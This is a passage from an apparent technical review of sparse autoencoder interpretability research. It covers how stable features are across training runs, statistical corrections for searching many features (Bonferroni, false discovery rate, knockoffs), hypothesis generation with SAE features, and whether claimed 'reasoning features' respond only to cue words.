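A feature's return across runs is no evidence that its label is right, because matching compares directions or encoder weights, not labels. If the living-room feature returned in all 96 runs, it would presumably still miss the French phrase each time. All the runs also use the same text, so a flaw in the corpus could produce the same misleading feature in every run.

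A match at 0.7 doesn't guarantee that two features are interchangeable in an intervention, either. Li gives a formula for how much the vectors that two matched features add to a layer differ, relative to the size of the first:

$$\text{error} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here *c* is the cosine between the two features' directions, ρ measures how closely their activations agree across tokens, and *r* is the ratio of their overall strengths. Li accepts an error of up to 0.25. If *c* is 0.7, two features that fire identically have an error of 2 − 1.4 = 0.6, which is above the limit. If *c* and ρ are both 0.95 and the strengths are equal, the error is about 0.2. In Li's image models, this calculation correctly predicted for at least 98.7% of matched pairs whether removing either feature would have nearly the same effect on the output.

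A feature that doesn't return in another run may still be meaningful. One of Paulo and Belrose's features fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.87. The matching algorithm paired it with a feature from the other run that fired on fragments of words, and the similarity between the two was only 0.10. The other dictionary may have had no such feature, or it may have split the same citations among several features, which one-to-one matching can't detect. Features found in more runs did have better labels on average, so a failure to return is a reason to test the feature further.

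Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute. Lim and colleagues reduce this by predicting a feature's stability from six statistics of a single run, including how crowded its neighbourhood is and how strongly it fires. Their predictions reached an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.61 for firing frequency alone. The method worked almost as well on larger Pythia models, but setting it up requires several runs on one model.

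### One decomposition or many

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", not a complete list of the features the model uses. On this view, there may be no single correct list, and researchers should choose the description that suits their purpose. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, also treats the existence of "true" features as an open question.

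Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue the opposite. They assume that a model builds every activation vector from a few "atomic" features (at most *K*), and that these features occur in rich enough combinations. They prove that no other dictionary of the same size can describe the same vectors exactly with at most *K* features each, and that any smaller one must sometimes use at least twice as many. For example, a vocabulary with the single word "sidewalktree" instead of "sidewalk" and "tree" is shorter, but it can't describe a tree on its own. Adding "nosidewalk" would solve that, but the vocabulary would then be as long as the original, and a lone tree would take two words instead of one.

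Their theory also predicts that small dictionaries learn the most common atomic features and larger ones add rarer ones. To test this, they trained SAEs on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of about 4,000 features also appeared in every larger dictionary they trained, up to 131,000. Dictionaries trained on different text collections shared 26–59% of their features. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variance, the overlap was mostly 0% and never above 15%. Changing the text is a much harder test than changing the seed, and the overlap between dictionaries is difficult to explain if the choice of features is largely arbitrary.

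However, the proof requires that no small group of features be redundant, so it doesn't cover the case in which Gerasimov and colleagues found instability. Any three directions in a plane are redundant, because two of them can be combined to make the third if negative amounts are allowed. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a unique answer where many features share a small subspace. The same limit applies to Ghosh and colleagues, who prove that training on less data eventually leads to the same features, but only by assuming a single best set exists.

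The two views differ most on how much of the instability better methods could remove. Song, Muhamed and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that researchers should report agreement between runs alongside reconstruction and sparsity. In an earlier version, *Position* (2025), they found that on artificial data this agreement closely tracked recovery of the true features, especially when the SAE's settings matched the data. They also warned that too high a *k* can make features unstable even when the reconstruction looks acceptable.

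To reduce the instability more directly, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most likely to reappear in another run, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It had fewer unstable features than an ordinary dictionary and explained almost as much variance. Its auto-interpretability score rose from 0.82 to 0.85, but it did slightly worse on two tests that remove features to change a classifier's output.

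Much of the instability therefore comes from the method, and the 30% for Llama doesn't measure the share of features that are real. The case for a complete and unique list of features is weaker. In the main GPT-2 setting, about 8% of TopK features stayed unstable even after long training, and the only type of SAE that almost eliminated unstable features also explained less of the activations.

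## Picking the features that separate two sets of texts

Researchers often search a whole dictionary for features that fire more on one group of texts than on another. Even a feature that appears in every training run can fire more on one group by chance, and a search through thousands of features will find some that do. The best-known warning about such searches comes from brain imaging.

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it which emotion each person was feeling. A typical scan covers about 130,000 small cubes, and the team tested each cube for a difference between the photographs and periods of rest. They used a threshold of *p* < 0.001, which means that if there were no real difference,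 a difference at least this large would appear in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tests. A cluster in the salmon's brain cavity and another in its spinal column appeared to be active. With 130,000 tests, about 130 cubes would pass this threshold by chance. When the team corrected for the number of tests, no active cubes remained, even at much more lenient thresholds.

Uncorrected results were common at the time. Bennett and colleagues found that 74% of the relevant 2008 papers in the journal *NeuroImage* used a correction, but only 9 of 42 posters at a conference did.

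Méloux and colleagues (2025) got a similar result from a BERT with random weights in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. They ran 300 film-review sentences through it and checked whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with the sentences' sentiment. Some of the correlations had *p*-values below 0.05, although the network had learned nothing. They deliberately didn't correct for multiple comparisons, and they don't expect these correlations to survive that correction.

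They call this the easy case. In harder cases, an effect is well above chance but no larger than in a randomized network, as with the label scores for the random versions of Pythia. Correction can't remove such an effect, but comparing the trained model with randomized copies can reveal it. If the effect is larger in the trained model than in any of 20 randomized copies, the *p*-value is 1/21, just under 0.05.

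### Counting false finds

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, look for features that distinguish one chat model's responses from another's. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses features to find signs of AI-written text.

Suppose a researcher has a dictionary of 16,384 features and two groups of 500 texts. One feature fires on 31 texts in one group and 14 in the other. A standard test gives *p* = 0.0095, which would be fairly good evidence if the researcher had chosen this feature in advance. But if the researcher tests all the features, about 0.01 × 16,384 = 164 will pass a threshold of 0.01 even if the groups don't differ. The number is lower if many features are rare, because in an exact test a feature that fires on fewer than eight of the 1,000 texts can't reach 0.01.

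The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable risk of error by the number of tests. For a risk of 0.05 and 16,384 tests, the threshold for each test is 0.05/16,384, or about 0.000003. The chance of one or more false positives is then at most 5%, no matter how the features are related.

This protection makes real differences harder to detect. To pass, the feature in the example would have to fire on 51 texts in the first group instead of 31. A feature that fires on fewer than 20 texts would fail even if all of them were in the same group.

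In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) show how strict thresholds can mislead in brain imaging. In one dataset, only a region on the right side of the brain passed the threshold, although the full results showed a much more symmetrical response. They recommend highlighting the results that pass and showing the rest more faintly. Someone searching a dictionary of learned features could likewise publish every feature's difference between the two sets of texts and mark the features that pass.

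### Controlling the share of false finds

A less strict approach is to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false finds among the selected features. The Benjamini–Hochberg method ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest. With *m* tests and an acceptable rate of *q*, the limit at rank *i* is

$$\frac{i}{m}\,q$$

The researcher finds the last *p*-value that is within its limit, then selects that feature and every feature ranked above it. Here is an example with ten features and *q* = 0.05:

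| Rank | *p*-value | Limit | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 | No |
| 6 | 0.210 | 0.030 | No |

The other four *p*-values are larger still. The third feature's *p*-value exceeds its limit, but the feature is selected because the fourth passes. Without correction, five features would pass at 0.05, and with a Bonferroni correction only one would.

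The 5% is an average over many searches, so the share of false finds in any one search may be higher. The method also assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in a particular way. This is hard to establish for SAE features, which overlap and compete with one another.

### From features to tested hypotheses

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, reduce the number of tests by using separate texts for the search. Their method, HypotheSAEs, looks for concepts that predict an outcome, such as which of two headlines gets more clicks. It has three steps, followed by a test:

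1. **Train the SAE.** An existing model turns each text into a single vector of 1,536 numbers, and a TopK SAE learns features from these vectors.
2. **Select features.** A regression predicts the outcome from the features, with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. The team adjusts the penalty until exactly 20 features remain.
3. **Label them.** GPT-4o sees ten texts on which a feature fires strongly and ten on which it fires weakly, and names a concept that separates them. It does this three times, and the team keeps the label that best separates a further 200 texts.
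4. **Test the labels.** GPT-4o-mini judges whether each label fits each held-out text. A second regression predicts the outcome from all 20 sets of judgements together. A label survives if its coefficient has a *p*-value below 0.05/20 = 0.0025.

The first three steps don't use the held-out texts, so the correction needs to cover only 20 tests. Testing all 4,096 features in the team's largest dictionary would have required a threshold about 200 times as strict.

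| Texts | Outcome | Training | Validation | Held-out | Labels that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of headlines from the website Upworthy | Which got more clicks | 8,800 | 1,000 | 4,400 | 15 of 20 |
| Restaurant reviews from Yelp | Star rating | 200,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 15 of 20 |
| Excerpts from speeches in the US Congress, 2005–07 | Speaker's party | 114,000 | 16,000 | 12,000 | 15 of 20 |

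Of the 60 labels, 45 survived. If none were related to the outcomes, only about 60 × 0.0025 = 0.15 would survive on average. The best of three rival methods produced 24 labels that survived. In a larger run on the Congress data, 33 of 100 labels survived, and 28 of these still predicted the speaker's party after Movva and colleagues accounted for 300 partisan phrases from an earlier study.

The SAE contributed a good deal to this result, but the method can work without one. When Movva and colleagues selected 20 of the 1,536 numbers in the text vectors directly and labelled them, 30 of 60 labels survived. A surviving label is therefore evidence about the texts and the outcome, but it doesn't show that the SAE found a direction with special meaning.

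A label can also survive when its effect is small. One surviving label for Congress was "discusses economic growth or growth rates". Excerpts that fit it were only one percentage point more likely to come from a Republican, and the label alone had an AUC of 0.50, no better than guessing.

### How an inaccurate label loses the difference

A feature may predict the outcome well even though its label does not. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much a label can lose. Let *S* be the absolute difference in the average outcome between texts with and without something, with outcomes scaled from 0 to 1. Then

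$$|S_{\text{label}} - S_{\text{feature}}| \le \frac{1 - \min(\text{precision},\ \text{recall})}{\min(P_{\text{no fit}},\ P_{\text{silent}})}$$

As in the audit of GPT-4's explanations, precision is the share of texts fitting the label that activate the feature, and recall is the share of texts activating the feature that fit the label. *P*(no fit) is the share of all texts that don't fit the label, and *P*(silent) is the share of all texts that don't activate the feature.

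Suppose the average outcome is 0.7 when a feature fires and 0.5 when it doesn't, a difference of 0.2. The feature fires on 5% of texts, its label fits 5%, and 4.5% of texts do both, so precision and recall are both 90%. Sorting the texts by the label instead of the feature can then change the difference by at most 0.1/0.95, or about 0.105, which leaves a difference of at least 0.095. If precision and recall both fall to 80%, the limit rises to 0.21 and there may be no difference left. The audited GPT-4 explanations of GPT-2 neurons, with average precision of 64% and recall of 50%, would be far too inaccurate for the limit to be useful.

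In an experiment on the Yelp reviews, the team wrote ten labels for each of 20 features and compared each feature's most accurate label with its least accurate one. On held-out reviews, the most accurate labels together explained 76% of the variation in ratings, and the least accurate explained 61%. For one feature, the better label described disputes about billing or refunds, while the worse one described a restaurant's attempt to respond to a complaint. Only the better label was significantly related to the rating. When a label fails on held-out text, it may therefore be worth relabelling the feature before discarding it.

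### Choosing and confirming on separate texts

Correction limits the number of false positives, but it doesn't make the measured differences accurate. Bennett and colleagues treat this as a separate error, which occurs when researchers select results because they are large and then measure their size on the same data.

Suppose each of 16,384 unrelated features fires on 5% of texts in both groups in the long run. In a sample of 500 texts per group, the feature with the largest gap will typically fire on about 8% of one group and 2% of the other. On new texts, it will fire on about 5% of each group. Measuring it again on the original sample would only show the same chance gap. Real differences also tend to look larger than they are, because picking the features with the largest gaps favours those whose difference chance has exaggerated.

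Splitting the texts solves this problem only if the two parts are separate. Upworthy sometimes used the same headline in several experiments, so Movva and colleagues kept identical headlines from appearing in both the training and held-out sets. They cut long speeches into excerpts but kept all excerpts from one speech in the same set. For the final test, they used only one excerpt per speech, since excerpts from the same speech are not independent evidence. The split no longer helps if a researcher sees the held-out results, rewrites the labels and tests them again on the same texts.

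An uncorrected search is a reasonable way to start if researchers plan a separate test. Bennett and colleagues accept a looser threshold for choosing a brain region that researchers will test on independent data. Méloux and colleagues likewise say their statistical framework is not meant for exploratory work.

### Decoy features

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses decoys, called knockoffs, instead of *p*-values. A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a feature that has the same correlations with the other features. It is generated without using the outcome, so it can predict the outcome only by chance or through its correlations with the real features.

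A regression then predicts the outcome from all the features and all their knockoffs together. If β*ⱼ* is the coefficient of feature *j* and β̃*ⱼ* is that of its knockoff, the feature's score is

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

When a feature adds no information about the outcome, it is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of features that lose by at least *t* is therefore an estimate of how many useless features win by at least *t*. The method selects every feature with a score of at least *t*, using the smallest *t* for which

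$$\frac{1 + \text{number with } W_j \le -t}{\text{number with } W_j \ge t} \le q$$

Enkhbayar applied this to film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, using an SAE for Pythia-70M with 32,768 features. With 4,096 sentences, the 512 most active features and *q* = 0.1, the method selected 129 features at a threshold of 0.158. At most 11 features can have lost to their knockoffs by that margin, because the formula adds 1 to the number of losses, and 12/129 is 9.3% while 13/129 is 10.1%.

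The guarantee depends on the quality of the knockoffs. Enkhbayar drew them from a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution, but SAE activations are never negative and are often exactly zero. One of the highest-scoring features fires on only 5% of the sentences, while a Gaussian copy would be nonzero on nearly all of them. So the true share of false finds could differ from 10%. The method also needed more sentences than features, so the search left out 98% of the dictionary, including its rarest features.

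A feature can fail the test without being noise or a spurious correlation, though Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% of the tested features are one or the other. A feature for film titles could be meaningful but unrelated to sentiment, and two features that carry the same information about sentiment can each look unnecessary beside the other. A strongly negative score doesn't show that a feature is misleading either, because useless features should lose to their knockoffs about half the time.

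The study also reports that the selected features' average score was 5.4 times the average absolute score of the rejected ones. This comparison repeats the error of selecting and measuring on the same data. Even random scores with a bell-shaped distribution would give a ratio of about 2 if the top quarter were selected. The classifier's 77% accuracy was likewise measured on the sentences used to fit it. Repeating the selection on other reviews would be a better check.

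### More features than texts

Many studies have only a few hundred texts, too few for this knockoff procedure. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) presents a test for economists who might have a few hundred written answers from an experiment and an SAE with 10,000 features. The researcher turns each answer into a list of ones and zeros showing which features fired, then tests every feature for a difference between the treatment and control groups.

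In Carlson's example of testing without correction, the treatment affects 100 of the 10,000 features and the test detects all of them. A 5% significance threshold also lets through 5% of the other 9,900, or 495 features, so about 83% of the 595 detected features are false positives.

Carlson's method limits the probability of making *k* or more false finds, where the researcher chooses *k*. With *k* = 10 and a 5% limit, the chance of ten or more false finds is at most 5%. In outline, a computer simulates many datasets that have no real differences but in which the features vary together as they do in the observed data, so the researcher doesn't have to assume that the features are independent. It records the *k*th largest test statistic from each dataset and sets the cutoff at a value that only 5% of these exceed. The guarantee is approximate, improves with sample size, and requires *k* to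 stay small.

The features must also be fixed independently of the texts under test. Carlson meets this condition by using an SAE already trained on other text. Unlike Movva and colleagues, Carlson doesn't use the outcome to narrow down the features, because that could discard real effects and give researchers more room to influence the result.

The two methods also test different claims. Carlson computes *p*-values for the features, then labels them and scores the labels' accuracy separately on held-out texts. The finding that a treatment changes how often feature 2 fires could therefore be correct even if the label "mentions of politics" is wrong. Movva and colleagues test the label itself, so a label that passes predicts the outcome even if the original feature was unreliable, which makes their result more useful for claims about what people write.

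### Using SAEs to propose concepts

In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that proposing concepts is what SAEs do best. They point out that the main negative results concern concepts researchers specified in advance. To detect a known concept, a researcher can train a classifier on the full activation vectors, which contain at least as much information as the SAE's features, or ask a language model. Neither method will list concepts that nobody has thought of.

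Once a search has suggested a concept such as "mentions being surprised", a person or model can mark every text for it without using the feature. If the feature had missed half the headlines about surprise, this marking would show it. Missing that many would be much more serious in a monitor that relied on the feature.

This persuasively explains why HypotheSAEs can succeed with features that might fail as detectors. But checking the proposals doesn't reveal concepts that the dictionary missed, such as refusal, which the dictionary trained on the Pile largely missed. Direct marking also works only for concepts that are visible in the text. Peng and colleagues' other main example is a model that seems to plan a rhyme before writing the line. Researchers had to intervene on the model to confirm this.

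Peng and colleagues acknowledge the objection that the most important problems, such as steering a model, may involve known concepts. They also cite newer studies in which SAEs do better on such tasks, so the division between known and unknown concepts may become less sharp.

### Differences that are not due to chance

All these corrections protect against chance differences between samples, but not against confounds, which are other differences between the groups that produce the result. A confound will also appear in new texts, and more data will only make the result look more significant. Suppose a difference in formatting makes a feature fire on 5% of one group and 4% of the other. With 500 texts per group, the *p*-value would be about 0.45. With 50,000 per group, it would be far below the Bonferroni threshold for 16,384 features. A few words characteristic of one group can also be a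 confound, which matters for features said to detect reasoning.

In the Congress results, excerpts with the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" were 30 percentage points more likely to come from a Republican. But Republicans controlled both chambers in 2005–07, and the majority party handles much of the procedural business, so the phrase may reflect majority status more than party. The same may be true of two other labels linked to Republicans, about committee hearings and the scheduling of votes. Repeating the analysis on a Congress with a Democratic majority would help separate the two explanations.

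*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends HypotheSAEs so that feature selection accounts for other variables the researcher specifies. This can help with a confound such as a text's topic or date, but only if someone has thought of it and recorded it.

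## Features said to detect reasoning

Some language models write out a long chain of steps, called a trace, before they answer. Traces contain many characteristic words, such as "wait" and "alternatively". A feature that fires more on traces than on other text might respond to the reasoning or only to the wording. Several teams have presented such features as part of how a model reasons. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of candidates in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* and found none that met their criteria.

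### The case for reasoning features

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, make a detailed case for such features. They studied a version of Meta's Llama with 8 billion parameters that had learned to reason from the traces of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. They compared the wording of R1's traces with that of ordinary worked solutions to the same problems, and chose ten words that mark hesitation, reflection or a change of approach. They then scored each of the 65,536 features in their SAE:

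$$\text{score}_i = n_i H_i^{0.7} - e_i$$

Here *n*ᵢ is feature *i*'s share of all feature activation near the ten words, from two tokens before to three after, and *e*ᵢ is its share everywhere else. *H*ᵢ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten words, so a feature that responds only to "wait" gets a low score. The team read examples for the 200 highest-scoring features and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

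Steering experiments support their reading. The team amplified each of the 46 features on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and tested ten of them on two harder benchmarks, AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). Their published results include six features that raised accuracy on all three. The best of these raised the AIME score from 53.3% to 66.7% with slightly shorter traces, so longer thinking can't explain that gain. Another feature lengthened the traces by 14% to 21%. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports a similar benefit, a 7-point gain in accuracy from steering a model out of mistaken lines of reasoning.

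The 46 features also seem to come from reasoning training. Galichin and colleagues trained an SAE on the original Llama, then continued its training on reasoning text, on the reasoning model, or on both. They counted a feature as present if some direction in the SAE's dictionary had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. None of the 46 was present at the start. After the SAE was trained further with reasoning text alone, 4% were present, and with the reasoning model alone, none were. With both, 60% or 51% were present, depending on which was introduced first.

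This is better evidence than a list of top examples, but it has gaps. The AIME gain is four more problems out of 30, and it comes from the best of ten features. The team measured the MATH-500 gains on the same problems it had used to pick the features, which exaggerates them. Reasoning training also teaches a model to write "wait" and "alternatively", so features for such words could appear at the same stage as features for reasoning.

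### Three criteria and a ranking

Ma and colleagues call a feature a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria:

- **Reasoning specificity:** it fires reliably on text that involves reasoning, and much less on other text.
- **Non-spurious correlation:** it does not fire on other text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
- **Semantic invariance:** its activation stays about the same when someone rewords the text without changing the logic.

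Researchers have looked for candidate features by contrastive selection, which means ranking features by how differently they respond to two sets of texts. Other studies of reasoning use similar contrasts. For example, *How Does Chain of Thought Think?* by Chen, Plaat and van Stein compared features from models solving mathematics problems with and without step-by-step prompting.

Ma and colleagues took 1,000 reasoning texts and 1,000 passages from the Pile, each up to 64 tokens long, and recorded a feature's highest activation in each text. They ranked the features by Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two averages in units of the typical spread:

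$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_R - \bar{a}_N}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{(n_R - 1)s_R^2 + (n_N - 1)s_N^2}{n_R + n_N - 2}}$$

*R* stands for reasoning text, *N* for other text, and *n* for the number of texts. Each *s* on the right is a standard deviation. Suppose a feature's highest activation averages 6 on reasoning text and 2 on other text, with standard deviations of 6 and 4. With equal numbers of each kind of text, *s* is about √((36 + 16)/2) = 5.1, and *d* is (6 − 2)/5.1, or 0.78. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

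The team took the top 100 features that passed a correction for multiple tests. In the main experiments, their average *d* ranged from 0.68 to 1.04. Even a large *d* leaves a lot of overlap between reasoning and ordinary texts, so the features were individually weak detectors even before any adversarial testing. In one set of 100 features with an average *d* of 0.83, the average AUC was 0.67, meaning that a reasoning text outscored an ordinary one only about two-thirds of the time.

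The study covers 22 configurations. Fourteen pair each of two reasoning datasets, one of mathematics and one of general questions, with seven choices of model and layer. Six more use three other models, and the last two replace Cohen's *d* with other rankings.

### Inserting a few tokens into ordinary text

If a feature detects reasoning, a few stray words should not make it fire. For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues found the tokens, pairs and triples of tokens on which it fired most strongly, and inserted some of these into 500 ordinary passages. They tried eight methods, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the passage or replacing random words with them. For each feature, they kept the method with the largest effect, again measured by Cohen's *d*.

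Adding up the 14 main configurations gives 1,400 results, though some features appear more than once:

| Effect of the inserted tokens | Cohen's *d* | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 614 (44%) |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 167 (12%) |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 255 (18%) |
| Negligible | Below 0.2, or not significant | 364 (26%) |

The share of candidates that responded at all ranged from 45% to 90% across the 14 main configurations and from 43% to 96% across all 22. The paper's abstract incorrectly gives the first range for all 22.

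Picking the best of eight methods favours large effects, but with 500 passages in each group, chance alone would seldom produce a *d* of even 0.2, so it can't explain many of these results. A more serious problem is that the team compared the altered passages with unchanged ones. Any three odd words at the start of a passage may disturb a model, and inserting unrelated tokens would show how much of the increase comes from that disturbance.

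The size of the response also matters. In the main configuration with the lowest share of responding candidates (45%), the inserted tokens raised the features' average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 they reached on reasoning text. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text. A few very active features dominate the averages. For many others, the tokens reproduced only part of the response.

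A feature that responds to "wait" may also detect other things. Any detector of reasoning in text has to work from words, and "wait" is some evidence that a writer is about to reconsider. The test shows that the word is often enough to raise the activation, but it doesn't test whether the feature would still fire without it.

### From a label to a counterexample

For candidate features that hardly responded to inserted tokens, Ma and colleagues used the language model Gemini 3 Pro to search for counterexamples. They gave Gemini each feature's strongest tokens and some of the texts on which it fired, and Gemini proposed what the feature might detect. Gemini then wrote two kinds of text. The first contained the proposed pattern but no reasoning, and counted as a false positive if the feature reached at least half its highest activation on the reasoning texts. The second reworded the feature's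 top examples, and counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three false positives and three false negatives.

Feature 4010 in a dictionary for Gemma 3 4B fires on the word "I" in the phrase "First, I need to". Its top examples came from worked answers to simple arithmetic problems, including one that adds the marbles Olivia finds to those she already has, so a reader might well label it "planning the steps of a calculation". Gemini identified the phrase and generated two passages to test its effect. The first began "First, I need to wipe the table" and went on to describe crumbs and paper towels. The feature fired as strongly on this passage as on the arithmetic, at about 677. The second reworded the marble problem to begin "Start by noting the 7 marbles Olivia has originally". It still added 7 and 2 to get 9, but the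 feature barely fired.

The new label also needs correcting. Gemma processes text from left to right, so the activation on "I" can depend on "First," but not on "need to", which comes afterwards. The essential phrase may be just the three tokens "First, I". The insertion test missed this phrase, perhaps because it put triples at random points in a passage and this one normally opens a sentence. A feature that passes the insertion test may therefore still depend on a fixed phrase.

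Gemini classified none of the 248 features from the main configurations, up to 20 in each, as a genuine reasoning feature, and did so with high confidence for 236 of them. It also classified none of another 126 features from the remaining configurations as genuine. Many of the features responded to first-person planning language, and others to formal phrases such as "we are given".

### Why sparsity favours a fixed cue

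Ma and colleagues also prove a theorem that suggests why an SAE might learn the cue and miss the reasoning. Reasoning about marbles, a legal contract and a chess position involves very different content, but all three traces may contain "wait". The theorem describes an activation vector as the sum of a cue, which always points the same way, and content that varies from text to text:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

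Here *v*₁ is the direction of the cue and *a* is its strength. The content *g* is random and spread evenly over *k* − 1 other directions, and *b* sets its total strength. The dictionary has a feature for every direction, so it could represent the vector perfectly if there were no sparsity penalty.

With the penalty, the best code reduces every activation by λ/2 and sets any activation smaller than λ/2 to zero. (The theorem allows negative activations, and the same rule applies to their size.) Suppose *a* and *b* are both 1 and λ is 0.4, so the reduction is 0.2. The cue's activation falls to 0.8. If the content is spread over 100 directions, its typical strength along each one is 1/√100 = 0.1, so most of those activations become zero. On average, the code keeps about 1% of the content's squared length, compared with 64% of the cue's. It would keep about half the content if there were four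 directions and almost none if there were 400.

So the penalty in effect adds a fixed amount to the loss for each feature used. Representing one strong signal reduces the loss by more than that amount, but representing a hundred faint ones does not make up for a hundred penalties, even if together they carry as much information. The team proves a similar result for TopK SAEs, where only a limited number of features can be active at once and stronger signals displace the faint ones.

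The result depends on how the content is spread. If each piece of reasoning used a few strong directions instead of many weak ones, the code could keep them. The mathematics also doesn't require *v*₁ to represent a word. If a model had one direction that meant "I am checking my work" in every context, the penalty would favour that direction for the same reason. The theorem explains why an SAE would capture constant content over varied content, but only experiments can show whether the constant part is a word or a process. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as a motivation for their tests, not as a description of how SAEs train.

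### How much the failures prove

A search for counterexamples shows that a label has exceptions, but not how common they are. Someone looking for reasoning traces in a large collection might still find Feature 4010 useful, since few people write counterexamples like "First, I need to wipe the table". Running the same search on a feature with a well-tested label, such as the Arabic-script feature, would provide a comparison. If Gemini could also find counterexamples to that label within ten rounds, failing the test would be little evidence of a problem specific to reasoning features.

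Some of the counterexamples are also debatable. In one supposedly non-reasoning text, the narrator needs to work out which of a car's tyres looks low, and in another, someone is deciding which board is the bottom of a bookshelf. Many people would call that reasoning about everyday things. Conversely, Gemini turned a trace about the ethics of AI into a plain statement that the risks are greatest when developers collect data. This keeps a conclusion but drops the steps that led to it, so a reasoning feature should not activate on it. The marble example has neither problem. But Gemini both wrote the counterexamples and gave the final verdicts, and human judges who didn't know the activations could determine how many of the others are sound.

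The selection of candidate features may also have favoured those that respond to cues. According to the appendix, the reasoning texts were truncated to 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words. For a long trace, that would leave little more than the opening, where phrases such as "First, I need to" are common and reconsideration is rare. Taking the highest activation in each text favours a feature that fires strongly on one word over one that stays moderately active throughout. The Pile also contains arguments and explanations, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, so a feature that responded to reasoning everywhere might rank below one that responded to the style of a trace.

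The team used the same SAE as Galichin and colleagues but picked its own candidate features by Cohen's *d*, rather than testing the 46 they had chosen. Inserted tokens affected 77% of the team's candidates on the mathematics dataset and 59% on the general one, and none of the 40 that Gemini examined passed. These results cast doubt on the original labels but do not refute them.

The steering study is too small to settle the matter. Ma and colleagues amplified three features in Gemma 3 12B and describe the changes as minimal, but amplifying one of them cut the GPQA score from 37.9% to 13.6%. Guessing on GPQA's four-option questions would give about 25%, so the steered model probably often failed to give a usable answer, which isn't evidence about reasoning either way. The team argues more convincingly that steering a feature for "wait" can make a model write "wait" more often, and that this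 may improve its answers even though the feature represents only the word. The gains that Galichin and colleagues report are compatible with this explanation.

Finally, reasoning may involve many features at once, but the three criteria apply to one feature at a time. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this limit and allow that a feature may respond partly to a cue and partly to the reasoning. "Reasoning" is also a very broad concept, so a feature for one kind of step, such as giving up a failed plan, would be useful even if it did not respond to arithmetic.

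Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, looked for features of this narrower kind for five relations, including planning, cause and effect, and backtracking (abandoning one approach for another). "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" expresses backtracking without the word "wait", while "Please wait by the entrance" contains the word but no backtracking. They fixed each feature and its threshold before testing it on passages rewritten to remove either the cue words or the relation.

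Two SAEs trained on single tokens recognized fewer than 5% of the backtracking passages after the cue words were removed, which supports Ma and colleagues. But an SAE trained on averages over 32 to 512 tokens recognized 66%, with the same model, layer and training text. Averaging reduces the influence of any one word, so the reliance on cue words may come partly from training on one token at a time. Even so, this SAE's feature detects backtracking in text the model reads, which may be a story about hikers, and doesn't show that the model is revising a plan of its own.

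### Correct solutions and complete ones

Comparing good reasoning texts with bad ones avoids the contrast between traces and ordinary prose but introduces another confound. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, used solutions that a model wrote during reinforcement learning, which scores each attempt with a reward. They treated 1,000 high-reward solutions as good reasoning and 1,000 low-reward ones as bad. They then ran these solutions through Llama 3.1 8B and trained an SAE with 16,384 features on its activations.

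They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is near 1 if each text lies much closer to its own group than to the other, and near 0 if the groups overlap. The score was 0.005 with all the features and rose to 0.79 when they mapped the texts using only the features that distinguished the groups. Some separation was inevitable, because the team had picked those features for separating these same texts. A plot of the map would therefore look like proof that the SAE had found good reasoning even if it had not.

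The good solutions were also more complete. Their median length was 1,211 words, against 453 for the bad ones. 99% of them put a final answer in a box, compared with 69% of the bad ones, and all of them properly closed the reasoning section, compared with 83%. Two classifiers could partly tell good solutions from bad without the model's activations. A simple one that used only length and the presence of these two elements reached an AUC of 0.70, though with a wide margin of error, and one that used the words of the text reached 0.75 on held-out solutions.

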